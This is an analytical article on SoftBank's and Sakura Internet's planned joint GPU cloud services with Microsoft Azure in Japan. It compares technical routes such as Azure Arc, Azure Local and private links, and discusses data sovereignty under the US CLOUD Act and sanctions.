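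SoftBank had other ways to rent out GPUs. In November SoftBank (2025) listed a separate product called AI Data Center GPU Server, and it intended its December machines for dedicated rental from the start. Miyakawa may have been referring to these when he said "immediately". If so, Azure customers might get reserved machines before the flexible service that Infrinia makes possible.

At least one company outside the group has used the new cloud. On 13 July SoftBank (2026) announced a trial with Yaskawa Electric, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, in cooperation with Nvidia. Yaskawa used AI Data Center GPU Cloud as the development platform for a robot system that handles deformable objects. Such objects, typically cloth and cables, change shape when gripped, so a robot has to adjust to what its sensors detect instead of repeating a fixed movement.

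The trial matches the robotics use that Microsoft cited for the partnerships. Telecompaper's *SoftBank, Yaskawa Electric trial physical AI platform using GPU cloud* fairly calls it a proof of concept. The trial shows that a manufacturer could do useful development work on SoftBank's machines before the commercial launch. But Yaskawa was already a SoftBank partner and had engineers from SoftBank and Nvidia involved, so an ordinary customer would get less help. The companies also did not mention Azure, so the trial is not evidence that the joint service works.

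### SoftBank's own sovereign cloud

SoftBank already sells a cloud service, Cloud PF Type A, to organisations that want data sovereignty. It runs on Oracle Alloy, a platform from the American software company Oracle that lets other companies become cloud providers. SoftBank opened the service in eastern Japan in April 2026, the same month as Microsoft's announcement. It added western Japan on 30 September, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」を西日本リージョンでも提供開始* (2026).

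Under the arrangement SoftBank (2025) set out with Oracle in October, Oracle supplies the platform and more than 200 cloud and AI services from its own public cloud. SoftBank installs the platform in its Japanese data centres, operates it and sells it under its own brand. It also gives companies and local governments technical support and connects them over private networks.

The two companies' roles overlap in encryption, where SoftBank combines Oracle's key management service with one of its own. Encrypted data is unreadable without a key, so whoever controls the keys strongly influences who can read the data. Using both services gives SoftBank more control than using Oracle's alone, but it is unclear from the October announcement whether Oracle could ever obtain a usable key.

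A customer of Cloud PF Type A still depends on Oracle for the underlying software. Miyakawa indirectly acknowledged this in November 2025, when he said the Oracle collaboration offered sovereignty over data and operations and that SoftBank hoped to secure "technological sovereignty" later, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025). Even so, the division of work under Alloy is much clearer than in the planned service with Microsoft, because customers know that SoftBank runs Cloud PF Type A.

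Cloud PF Type A also offers Sarashina. AI services that use the model started in eastern Japan at the end of June and are due to start in western Japan in October, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026). SoftBank (2026) said in April that the services would draw on a company's internal documents to help users proofread text, write reports and program. A local government could use them on confidential files without sending anything to a model abroad.

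SB Intuitions built a version of Sarashina with about 460 billion parameters in fiscal 2024 and based its commercial product on one with 70 billion. In SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026), Miyakawa said that Japanese models were not yet competitive with overseas ones. SoftBank's strategy is to use models such as OpenAI's for the most demanding work and Sarashina for narrower tasks like handling call-centre enquiries.

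SoftBank has good reason to work with Microsoft even though the two compete. A customer with difficult problems may want the stronger models and business software available on Azure, which Cloud PF Type A cannot fully replace. But for simpler work on confidential documents, SoftBank has its own finished product and little reason to recommend waiting for a joint one.

AI Data Center GPU Cloud competes with the joint service even more directly. In RCR Wireless' *SoftBank targets sovereign AI demand in Japan*, a SoftBank spokesperson said the GPU cloud suits customers who face restrictions on sending data overseas. Microsoft described almost the same customers in April.

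### Other claims on its money and chips

SoftBank's largest new commitment to AI is in the United States. SB Neo, the venture it set up with SoftBank Group in July 2026, plans to start renting out AI computing in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. SoftBank Group named hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest clouds, among the intended customers. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, so SoftBank could supply it in the United States as well as Japan.

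The companies want SB Neo to reach 10 gigawatts eventually, 200 times the first phase at Tomakomai. They plan to expand in stages and are considering loans that lenders could recover only from the project, according to SoftBank's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). Such loans would limit SoftBank's losses if the American business failed. But SB Neo will use Infrinia too, so SoftBank's engineers in Sunnyvale may have to prepare the American launch while still finishing the Japanese service.

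By November, Miyakawa was preparing for weaker US demand for data centres and said SoftBank might look for growth in other markets, according to a Jiemian News (2026) report carried by the Chinese portal Sina. SoftBank was assessing the Democrats' midterm victory and growing opposition to new data centres. A US slowdown could leave SoftBank with more money and attention for Japan, but Miyakawa did not promise that.

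In Japan, SoftBank has invested in Noetra, which develops Japanese AI for robots. SoftBank is one of 44 investors, and Sony Group, NEC and Honda are also taking part, according to ケータイ Watch's *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資* (2026). Noetra is working on a multimodal foundation model, a large general-purpose model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images.

SoftBank would be an obvious supplier of the GPUs to train this model. If it supplied them, Noetra and Sarashina could together use much of the newest hardware. SoftBank's stake also gives it a reason to favour Noetra over a robotics company that comes to it through Azure.

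### What SoftBank might offer, and what it might keep

Azure's main attraction for SoftBank, as for Sakura, is its customers. Miyakawa said in February that most Japanese companies use overseas clouds, and that SoftBank wants to become one of their options. With a joint service, a company could try SoftBank's GPUs without leaving Azure.

SoftBank will need demand for computing power if it fills its Sakai and Tomakomai data centres. It expects its cloud and AI revenue to grow by about 30% a year, to roughly ¥430 billion in fiscal 2027. In *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长*, 李 reports a target of about ¥174 billion over two years for its Japanese AI data-centre business, mostly from hosting racks and supplying computing power. Azure customers could help SoftBank reach that target sooner.

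Miyakawa also expects Japanese companies to move from training models to running them in daily work. A company with its documents and applications on Azure would often want to run models from there, which would bring SoftBank steadier business than an occasional large training job.

But SoftBank would rather install the chips itself and sell cloud services than just lease buildings to Microsoft. In May Miyakawa said that profit margins were low in the usual arrangement, in which a data-centre company provides the building and a hyperscaler brings its own chips and systems. A joint service would let SoftBank install the chips, but SoftBank, like Sakura, could lose most of the cloud business to Microsoft.

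SoftBank could protect Cloud PF Type A and AI Data Center GPU Cloud by reserving the newest GPUs for its direct customers, especially when they are scarce. It might also keep Sarashina or its own key management service off Azure, or charge more for machines rented through Microsoft. Each step would be sensible, but SoftBank has not said that it will take any of them.

A prospective customer should ask for a contract that specifies the number of GPUs, the chip model and the date they will be available. Without those terms, a company that buys through Azure may have to wait behind SoftBank's own model developers and direct customers.

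## How Azure could be connected to a partner's GPUs

The companies have published only one outline of how a joint service might work, in a release that Sakura Internet and Microsoft Japan issued on 3 April. Customers would work in Azure, while the models would stay in Japan and Sakura's GPUs would do the computing.

Sakura and Microsoft do not appear to have published a more detailed design since, and SoftBank has not published one either. But Microsoft already sells most of the parts such a connection would need. It could attach a partner's machines to Azure with Azure Arc, or the partner could install Azure Local on its own hardware. A customer's application on Azure could also use a private line to call a model that the partner hosts. These possibilities are inferred from Microsoft's technical documents, and the companies have not said they will use any of them.

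### Control plane and data plane

A cloud's control plane is the software that signs users in, starts and stops machines, applies policies and keeps logs. Its data plane is the machines, storage and network links that hold and process the customer's data. When an engineer clicks a button to start a training job, the request goes to the control plane. The files that the job reads and the GPUs that process them are in the data plane.

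Microsoft runs both the control plane and the GPUs for an ordinary Azure service. In a joint service, SoftBank or Sakura would run at least the GPUs. According to the joint release, the management functions are in the Azure environment, which suggests that Microsoft would run much of the control plane. Microsoft's English statement that Azure's global capabilities "extend into this environment" also suggests this.

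The control plane handles far less data than the data plane, but someone with enough control-plane rights can stop a job or start a program that reads the customer's files.

Suppose a gearbox manufacturer has 50 terabytes (TB) of photographs and sensor readings at its factory near Nagoya. It wants to adapt an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to recognise faults and explain them to maintenance staff, who already use an application on Azure. The company has to sign in, upload the data, start the training job, follow its logs, store the finished model and deploy it. The routes differ in where they send some of this information.

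### Attaching the partner's machines with Azure Arc

Azure Arc lets a company use Azure to manage machines outside Microsoft's data centres, including Kubernetes clusters. Microsoft recommends Arc for places that already have infrastructure and Azure Local for new or refreshed infrastructure. SoftBank and Sakura already have thousands of GPUs, so Arc is the more natural choice for them.

The partner would begin with a Kubernetes cluster. SoftBank's GPU cloud includes Kubernetes, but someone would have to install it on Sakura's bare-metal servers. The partner would then add the Arc agents, small programs that connect the cluster to Azure. Because these connections are always outbound, the partner does not have to open its firewall to incoming connections.

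To run training jobs, the cluster also needs an extension for Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and tracking models. According to Microsoft's *Deploy Azure Machine Learning extension on AKS or Arc Kubernetes cluster*, jobs on Nvidia GPUs require an Nvidia plugin that the extension does not install by default. The partner then attaches the cluster to the workspace that the manufacturer's engineers use in Azure Machine Learning.

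Microsoft divides the work between an IT operations team, which sets up the cluster, and a data science team, which picks it from a list and sends it jobs. In a joint service, the partner could handle IT operations and the manufacturer could do the data science. The manufacturer's engineers would see Sakura's GPUs as one more place to run a job, but they could not use every Azure tool on them. In March 2026, Microsoft listed Kubernetes clusters as training targets for automated machine learning and pipelines, but not for its visual designer.

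The factory data could take two paths. Microsoft says that customers can meet residency requirements by keeping data on their own premises during training, so the manufacturer could probably send its 50 TB straight to storage at the partner's site. But Microsoft tells customers who start training through its programming interface to upload their data and scripts to a storage account that the workspace can reach. If that account is in Azure, the photographs go to Microsoft's storage before they go to Sakura. Both paths can keep the data in Japan.

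Microsoft receives some information on either path. Microsoft's *Data exchanged between Azure Arc-enabled Kubernetes cluster and Azure* lists the number of machines in the cluster, their processor count, the Kubernetes version, a regular signal that the agents are running, and the agents' own logs. These items do not show the design of a customer's product, such as a gearbox.

The job's own logs are more sensitive. If the customer turns on Azure Monitor, the agents send metrics and logs from the customer's programs to a workspace in its Azure account. A carelessly written training script might put file names, production figures or part of a faulty record into an error message. The manufacturer should check what its scripts write before turning on Azure Monitor.

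Many companies use firewalls that decrypt outgoing traffic to inspect it, and Microsoft warns that some of these do not trust the certificates on Arc's servers. The partner may have to exempt Arc from inspection, which may concern its security staff because they could not then easily check what the agents send.

If the link to Azure drops, a running job should continue, because Kubernetes runs at the partner's site. The job's data, software and passwords would need to be there too. A job that reads from Azure storage would stall. The engineers could not start new jobs from Azure or see new logs, and after 15 minutes without a signal Azure would mark the cluster as offline.

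A certificate that lasts up to 90 days identifies the cluster to Azure. Microsoft says that if the certificate expires during a long break, the operator has to delete the connection and set it up again, and it recommends connecting at least every 30 days. Arc does not support clusters that can never reach Azure, so it would not suit a ministry that wants no link at all.

Under Arc, the cluster's operator manages the GPU drivers, so Sakura's H100s, H200s and B200s should work, though Microsoft and Sakura have not announced a tested combination. SoftBank's GB200s are more awkward because their main processors use the Arm design, unlike the Intel or AMD chips in most servers. Microsoft's *Use Azure RBAC on Azure Arc-enabled Kubernetes clusters* says that Azure RBAC, which controls what each user may do, does not support Arm clusters or managed Kubernetes services that restrict access to the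 cluster's main interface, as SoftBank's might. SoftBank could use Kubernetes' own access controls instead, but it would then have to keep two sets of permissions consistent. For example, when an engineer left the manufacturer, someone would have to remove that person from both.

### Installing Azure Local on the partner's hardware

With Azure Local, the partner would run Microsoft's software as the base layer on its servers. Azure Local is an operating system and a set of services that run virtual machines and Kubernetes on hardware outside Microsoft's data centres. The hardware's owner operates the system or hires another company to do so. In principle, Sakura could run Azure Local in Ishikari and offer the manufacturer a service that looks and behaves much like Azure.

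Azure Local has to be the operating system on each server, so Sakura could not also rent that server out as a bare machine. SoftBank would have to stop using at least part of Infrinia, its own software for dividing GPUs among customers. Microsoft also specifies the hardware through a catalogue of approved systems and detailed parts lists.

The GPUs are the biggest obstacle. As of June 2026, Microsoft supported seven Nvidia models for Kubernetes on Azure Local: the A2, A16, T4, L4, L40, L40S and RTX PRO 6000. It did not support the H100, H200, B200 or GB200, which make up all of Sakura's fleet and most of SoftBank's. Nvidia's *Microsoft Azure Local Support* lists a few more models, such as the A40 and the RTX PRO 4500, but these are also cards for ordinary servers, not the linked GPUs that developers use for large training jobs.

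The size of the virtual machines is another limit. The largest that Microsoft lists for these GPUs has two of them and 96 gigabytes of GPU memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the manufacturer's model needs 140 gigabytes before training starts. As a workaround, its engineers could compress the model to fit and train a small add-on. Upgrades also need a spare GPU in each machine and hang if there is none, which is inconvenient for a partner that wants to rent out every GPU.

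This may change. *Building Microsoft's Sovereign AI on Azure Local with NVIDIA RTX PRO* (meenagowdar, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's Azure Arc blog, said that Azure Local would add support for Nvidia's Rubin generation but gave no date. If Microsoft approves the model of Rubin server that Sakura has ordered, Azure Local could become a realistic choice for Sakura's new machines, but the existing ones would still need Arc or something else.

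In its ordinary form, Azure Local depends on Microsoft's cloud for much of its control plane. The operator chooses an Azure region for each installation, and Microsoft stores the data it exchanges with the Kubernetes clusters in that region. The partner would need to choose a Japanese region to keep this data in the country. If the link drops, the clusters can keep running for up to 30 days. Microsoft says their certificates then expire and they may stop working. A longer outage could therefore halt the manufacturer's training as well as its monitoring of that training.

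### The disconnected mode

In the disconnected mode that Microsoft (2026) announced on 24 February, Azure Local's control plane also runs on site. The manufacturer's engineers would open a local copy of the Azure portal, sign in through a local identity system and start their work without sending a request to Microsoft.

With disconnected operations, Azure keeps a record of the installation for billing and support but receives no metadata from the site, according to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*. The operator can connect the control plane to Azure occasionally, which makes updates and support easier, or leave the installation air-gapped, with no link to Azure, and carry updates in and support logs out by hand. In either case, an outage at Microsoft or a cut cable would not stop a job.

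This independence requires extra hardware and work from the operator. In a description from December 2025, before general release, Microsoft required at least three machines for the control plane, each with 24 processor cores and 96 gigabytes of memory, in addition to the servers that do the customer's work. Microsoft listed Kubernetes and virtual machines among the Azure services available without a connection, but not Azure Machine Learning, so the manufacturer would probably have to start its training job with other tools.

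Customers also need Microsoft's approval to buy the disconnected mode. In a March 2026 opinion piece, *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't*, *Computer Weekly* argued that a product is hardly sovereign if Microsoft can refuse to supply it. The magazine also cited Microsoft's own list of known faults, which included Kubernetes failing completely in air-gapped installations. The disconnected version was limited to about one rack, while the larger version needed a permanent link to Microsoft.

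Some of this criticism is now out of date. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that Azure Local could scale to thousands of machines, though a buyer should confirm that the largest size works without a connection. In version 2610 of Azure Local, Microsoft also raised the disconnected control plane's compliance with an industry security benchmark from 76% to 88%.

It is less clear whether Kubernetes now works in every air-gapped installation, so a partner would need to test that before promising anything to customers. The need for Microsoft's approval and the limited choice of services were still problems in July, when *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026) advised that only customers already invested in Azure Local and its management tools should consider the disconnected mode.

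Even if it worked, the disconnected mode would be an odd basis for the service described in April, because Microsoft Japan and Sakura promised that customers would keep Azure's flexibility. A separate copy of Azure in Ishikari would be limited to the capacity of the machines in the building, and the maintenance application on public Azure could not reach it without a new link. The disconnected mode makes more sense for a ministry or defence supplier that wants to keep its whole system separate.

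### Calling the partner's model over a private line

The manufacturer could also train the model without Azure. It would send the factory data to Sakura or SoftBank, train the model with the partner's tools and have the partner host the trained model. The maintenance application would stay on Azure and send each question to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

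Both partners have products that appear suitable. In October 2026 Sakura launched AI Engine Private Edition, which hosts a customer's model on dedicated GPUs and makes it available through an API. Sakura builds and monitors the system and responds to faults, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet launches dedicated generative AI platform for enterprises*. SoftBank's GPU cloud could do the same once ordinary companies can sign up.

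The application could reach the model over the public internet, but a manufacturer with trade secrets would probably prefer a private connection. Microsoft's ExpressRoute service links Azure to an outside network without crossing the public internet. A virtual private network is cheaper and sends encrypted traffic over an ordinary connection. Both can also carry Arc's traffic, so a partner could use Arc for training and a private line for daily use.

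Under this arrangement, Microsoft would have no agents on the GPU servers and would receive no information about the cluster. The training data would also stay off Azure. But the application would run on Azure, so every question and answer would pass through Microsoft's machines, along with any attachments, such as a maintenance worker's photograph of a cracked gear.

If the line fails, the model keeps running but the application cannot reach it. The factory could keep a second connection directly to the partner for urgent use. Azure connects only to an interface, so the type of GPU does not matter, and a GB200 would work.

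Such a connection does not need a joint service, so a capable customer could probably build one without waiting for Microsoft. But it does not fully match what the companies described in April, because the manufacturer would have two accounts and two sets of management tools, and Azure would not manage the GPUs. Arc is the closest match, ideally with a private line to carry its traffic.

The table follows the manufacturer's data through each route. It assumes that the company uploads its photographs directly to the partner.

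| Step | Azure Arc | Azure Local, disconnected | Partner's model, called from Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Request goes to Microsoft's identity service | Request stays at the partner's site | Request goes to the partner for training, and to Microsoft for the application |
| Upload | 50 TB goes from the factory to the partner | 50 TB goes from the factory to the partner | 50 TB goes from the factory to the partner |
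| Job | Instructions go through Azure to the partner | Instructions stay on the partner's site | Instructions go straight to the partner |
| Logs | Agents' logs go to Microsoft; the job's logs go to Azure if the customer chooses | Logs stay on site unless the operator exports them | Training logs stay with the partner; the application's logs stay in Azure |
| Finished model | Partner's storage, with a copy in Azure if the customer wants one | Partner's storage | Partner's storage |
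| Use | Questions and answers travel between Azure and the partner | Questions and answers stay on site or on a private network | Questions and answers travel between Azure and the partner |

### Moving 50 terabytes

The upload is the slowest transfer in the example. Fifty terabytes is 400 trillion bits, so a line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would need about 11 hours at its full rate. Real transfers rarely reach the full rate, and at 70% of it the upload would take about 16 hours. Over a 1-gigabit line, which is more typical of a factory, it would take at least four and a half days.

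If the manufacturer uploaded the data to Azure first and then copied it to Sakura, it would need another 11 hours and would have two copies to protect. Uploading directly to Sakura is simpler unless the data is already in Azure.

The manufacturer could leave the photographs in Azure and let Sakura's GPUs read them as needed. This would avoid a second copy, but training usually goes through the same data several times, and the photographs would have to be transferred each time. Suppose the GPUs could process all 50 TB in four hours with storage in the same building. Over a 10-gigabit line, the transfer alone would take at least 11 hours per pass. The GPUs would sit idle for almost two-thirds of that time, and the manufacturer would presumably still pay for them.

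Five passes would take about 56 hours this way. Copying the data once and then training would take 31 hours, and the company would not need to rent the GPUs during the first 11.

Distance adds a smaller delay. Azure's Japanese regions are around Tokyo and Osaka. Ishikari is more than 800 kilometres from Tokyo, so a request and its reply take roughly 10 milliseconds even on a direct fibre. If the factory data consisted of 25 million photographs and the program fetched them one at a time, the delays would total almost three days for each pass through the data. Software can hide most of this delay by requesting many files at once, but this doesn't increase the line's capacity.

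How close storage needs to be to the GPUs depends on the kind of data. At the training speeds assumed earlier for B200s, a server with eight of them would read only about 17,000 tokens a second when training a 70-billion-parameter model. That is around 70 kilobytes of text a second, and a 10-gigabit line can carry more than 10,000 times as much. A developer that trains on plain text could therefore keep its storage elsewhere without much loss, but photographs, video and dense sensor readings should be stored next to the GPUs.

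A single job should not use GPUs at two sites either. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange their results after every step. For a full update of the manufacturer's model, each exchange could be 140 gigabytes, which takes almost two minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second line, while the calculation may take seconds. A customer that runs out of GPUs at Sakura could not simply add a few from Azure to the same job.

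Azure and the partner would exchange much less data once training ends. The finished model is about 140 gigabytes, which takes a couple of minutes to copy. A question with a photograph is only a few megabytes, and a delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds hardly matters when the model takes several seconds to generate an answer. The line between Azure and the partner would therefore be adequate for daily use even if it were too slow for training.

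### What the partners still have to settle

Microsoft and its partners have to decide whose accounts people will use to sign in. The manufacturer would like its staff to use their existing Microsoft accounts, and Sakura could accept those. But then a fault in Microsoft's identity service might prevent an engineer from stopping a job running in Hokkaido, which would keep costing money. An emergency account at the partner would solve this, but someone would have to secure it. For disconnected sites, Microsoft announced in November that it had validated five outside identity products, which can support local sign-in in some cases. The partners also have to agree which of their own administrators can access the cluster, and how the customer would find out when they do.

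**Billing.** The partner can measure how long a customer holds its GPUs, while Azure can measure storage, logs and the use of its software. A single invoice would be easier for the customer, but Microsoft would have to trust the partner's meter or install its own. The companies also need a rule for who pays when GPUs sit idle. If a job holds 64 GPUs for six hours while it waits for data from Azure, the partner will want payment, and the customer may reasonably refuse. Azure also normally charges for data that leaves its network, so moving 50 TB out could result in a bill the customer did not expect.

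The manufacturer needs to know whom to call when something fails. With Azure Local, the owner of the hardware is responsible for daily operation, so the first contact would probably be Sakura or SoftBank, but a customer who works in the Azure portal will naturally call Microsoft. Whichever company answers needs access to enough of the logs to find the fault, and for sensitive work the customer may not want both companies to have that access.

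**Responsibility for faults.** If a training job stops after 60 hours, the cause might be a broken GPU, a cut line, an expired certificate, an error in Microsoft's extension or a mistake in the manufacturer's own script. Each company could show that its part worked as promised, even though the customer had no model.

The risk also grows with the number of parts. If Microsoft, the partner and the network operator each promised 99.9% availability, and their failures were independent, a service that needed all three would be available about 99.7% of the time. It would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 for each part alone. Cloud companies usually compensate customers with a credit against the fee for the part that failed. If the failure of a cheap network link ruined an expensive GPU job, the credit might cover very little of the loss, unless one company took responsibility for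 the whole service.

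## Who would control data processed this way

In either joint service, a Japanese company would run the GPUs, while Microsoft would probably still handle sign-in, job instructions and some of the logs. Prime Minister Takaichi welcomed the plan as a way to safeguard data sovereignty. Whether it would depends on where the data is, who runs the machines, which country's law can compel disclosure and who can switch the service off.

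In April, Microsoft promised only data residency and did not mention encryption keys or foreign demands for data. The middle column of the table is therefore an inference, which assumes that customers sign in and start jobs through Azure.

| | Azure region in Japan | Partner's GPUs, used through Azure | Partner's cloud alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | Mostly in Japan; some account and support data may be elsewhere | Training data with the partner in Japan; account data and some logs with Microsoft | With the partner in Japan, if the contract says so |
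| Who runs the machines | Microsoft | The partner runs the GPUs and Microsoft much of the control plane | The partner |
| Whose law can compel disclosure | Japanese and US law | Japanese law, plus US law for whatever Microsoft holds or controls | Japanese law, plus US law if the partner is subject to US jurisdiction |
| Who can switch it off | Microsoft | Either company | The partner |

### Where the data is and who runs the machines

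If a hospital in Osaka used ordinary Azure to adapt an AI model to read patient scans, it would choose a Japanese region, and Microsoft would store the scans there. Other records may leave Japan, because Azure runs certain services, including parts of its sign-in system, for several countries at once, and an engineer abroad may need to examine a fault in Japan.

Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft's technical director for the French public sector, told senators in June 2025 that European customers had a contractual guarantee covering data in storage, in transit and during processing. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* quotes him as saying that the data had not left the EU since January 2025. Microsoft's April statement on Japan doesn't include these details, so the hospital would need to find them in its contract.

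In a joint service, the scans could go straight to the partner's data centre, which is also in Japan, so the main change would be who operates it. Sakura or SoftBank employees would maintain the GPU servers and control entry to the building, but the hospital would still have to trust Microsoft with much of the control plane.

In May 2026, Sakura Internet told a working group of Japan's communications ministry that it does not look at customers' data, even where it technically could, and that only a limited number of necessary staff can enter its management systems. It also said that it cannot read data that customers encrypt themselves. Much the same is true of most clouds, and without extra protection the hospital has to trust Sakura not to look at its data.

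If the hospital used only Sakura's cloud, it would have one operator to check. SoftBank's Cloud PF Type A would also give it a single Japanese operator, but that operator depends on Oracle's software.

### What the CLOUD Act says

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act is a 2018 US law that grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. US investigators wanted the contents of an MSN.com email held in a data centre in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then ruled that there was nothing left to decide.

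The central provision is in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services, including cloud providers, to preserve or disclose a customer's communications and records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether or not they are in the United States. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, explains that the data's location therefore no longer determines whether a provider must preserve or disclose it.

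The provision extends older obligations to data abroad, so investigators still need the right kind of order. They normally need a warrant to get the contents of files, which a judge issues after finding probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which does not require probable cause, can be enough to get a subscriber's name, network addresses and session times.

Global Data Review (2019) describes the Act's second part as a framework for agreements between countries on cross-border requests. If a country has such an agreement, a provider gets a specific right to ask a US court to cancel an order that conflicts with that country's law. Britain and Australia have signed agreements, but Japan does not appear to have one. Without one, Microsoft would have to rely on comity, the older principle that courts give weight to another country's legal interests.

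Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) separately allows US intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' data from US cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers abroad, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate (Richard, 2025). A hospital is an unlikely target, but a defence supplier or ministry has more reason to worry.

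### Which data a US order could reach

In an ordinary Azure region, Microsoft would hold the hospital's scans, finished model and logs. A valid US order could cover all of them even if they never left Japan.

The legal benefit of a Japanese operator is that Microsoft would not possess the scans if the hospital uploaded them directly to Sakura. An investigator who wanted them would have to approach Sakura or the hospital, most likely through the Japanese authorities.

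Microsoft might still have control of the scans, depending on a system design that the companies have not published. When deciding whether a company controls documents, some American courts ask whether it has a legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it has the practical ability. If Microsoft could only send a training job to Ishikari and learn whether it had finished, it would have neither. But if a Microsoft administrator could start a program on the cluster and copy its storage, a court might well find that Microsoft had the practical ability.

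Using a Japanese operator does not change who controls the data that stays in Azure. That data includes the names and sign-in history of the hospital's staff, any logs the hospital sends to Azure Monitor and any copies of scans in Azure storage. Even without the files, logs of a company's training jobs could show when it started a secret project and who worked on it.

Running the application on Azure for daily use could undo much of the benefit, because every new patient's scan would pass through Microsoft's machines. To avoid this, the hospital would have to run the application on the partner's cloud or its own computers too.

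If the data is processed only in a partner's cloud, a US court's power to demand it depends on whether the partner is subject to US jurisdiction. According to a paper from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the CLOUD Act also binds American subsidiaries of foreign companies. SoftBank has one in Sunnyvale, which develops the software for its GPU cloud. If engineers there could log in to the live Japanese system, a US court might order the subsidiary to produce data from it. If they only wrote the software and sent it to Japan, the case for such an order would be much weaker.

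Sakura's business is more concentrated in Japan, so its exposure looks smaller, though it may not be zero. Richard says the Act can cover data held by non-American companies with American customers. That sounds broader than Global Data Review's account, in which the provider must be subject to US jurisdiction. Having American customers can help establish jurisdiction but would not automatically do so.

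Japanese investigators can also obtain warrants for electronic records, and Sakura, SoftBank and Microsoft's Japanese business would all have to comply. Data sovereignty would let the hospital object in a court in its own country, but it would not prevent every government from obtaining the scans.

### What Microsoft told French lawmakers

Microsoft's best-known answer on this subject came on 10 June 2025, when Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Senator Dany Wattebled asked him about data that French public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft through their central purchasing organisation. He wanted to know whether Carniaux could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*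 reports that Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

According to heise's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux said that Microsoft checks each request and must comply unless the request is formally unfounded. Microsoft wants to tell the customer, but must first ask the US authorities for permission.

Critics said this confirmed what they had long argued. BornCity called the idea of a sovereign EU cloud run with American companies "legally dead". In *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*, Techzine repeated its earlier view that Microsoft's sovereign plans were "a bit of a sham". Experts were less united. For *Microsoft's sovereignty debacle*, heise asked two of them about the testimony, and the headline gives the range of opinion as "flowery advertising" to "no panic".

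Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave a fuller defence, also under oath, to a National Assembly inquiry on 13 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records her saying that the CLOUD Act does not give automatic or mass access, since a judge must approve each request for content. She said that Microsoft does not give authorities its customers' encryption keys, is contractually committed to contesting requests in court, and had once won a case in a US federal court over a FISA order. She also said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations and knew of one case involving a private company in the previous three years.

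That number is very low for a company of Microsoft's size and is the strongest point in its favour. But at the same hearing, a Google representative said US rules prevented Google from giving details of FISA requests, so its report shows only broad ranges. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, doubted that any company could publish exact counts when some requests are secret.

De Bilbao was less clear about what Microsoft would do after losing in court. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the company would then have a legal duty to hand over the data. De Bilbao again cited Microsoft's record and its practice of contesting requests, said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer. Chatelain concluded that Microsoft would have that duty. Carniaux had already said so in 2025, and the text of the CLOUD Act supports their conclusion.

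The same reasoning applies to Azure in Japan, because the obligation arises from Microsoft being an American company that controls the data. But Japanese customers may have weaker contractual protection. De Bilbao told a committee in Paris that Microsoft contests requests in Europe "and the rest of the world", but customers in Japan cannot enforce that statement. Some of the promises she listed, such as the commitment to respect EU law in every case, are in European contracts.

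For most companies, a US warrant for their files is a remote risk, and paying heavily to avoid it would be a mistake. Richard reports that French cloud services certified as immune to foreign law cost 25% to 40% more than uncertified services from the same provider. Her committee narrowed a bill on sovereign hosting to sensitive data, partly because France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said that foreign powers were not equally interested in all the data that public bodies hold. A Japanese buyer could sort its data in the same way and keep only the most sensitive data off Azure.

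### Who could switch the service off

A customer would more plausibly lose control because of sanctions than because of a warrant. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026), the record of a March hearing, discusses Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom US sanctions cut off from American companies' services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

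Japan is a close US ally, so its hospitals and ministries are unlikely targets, but a trading company with business in a sanctioned country is a more likely one.

In an ordinary Azure region, Microsoft can suspend the whole service. In a joint service, it could block sign-in and new jobs, although the GPUs in Ishikari would keep running. The partner could also turn off the machines. A customer would therefore depend on both companies for access, unless it had a separate account with the partner.

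France has tried to separate a cloud service more fully from Microsoft. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but has no physical connection to its public cloud. De Bilbao said that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control. According to PPC Land, Microsoft acknowledged to the Senate in 2025 that a break in US technology links would still affect Bleu. Under the April plan for Japan, customers would work inside Azure itself, so they would depend on Microsoft more than Bleu's customers do.

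Microsoft could not suspend an account that a customer held only with Sakura or SoftBank. But both companies need American chips and software updates, which the US government could restrict. Machines already in place would not stop immediately, but would gradually become harder to repair and secure.

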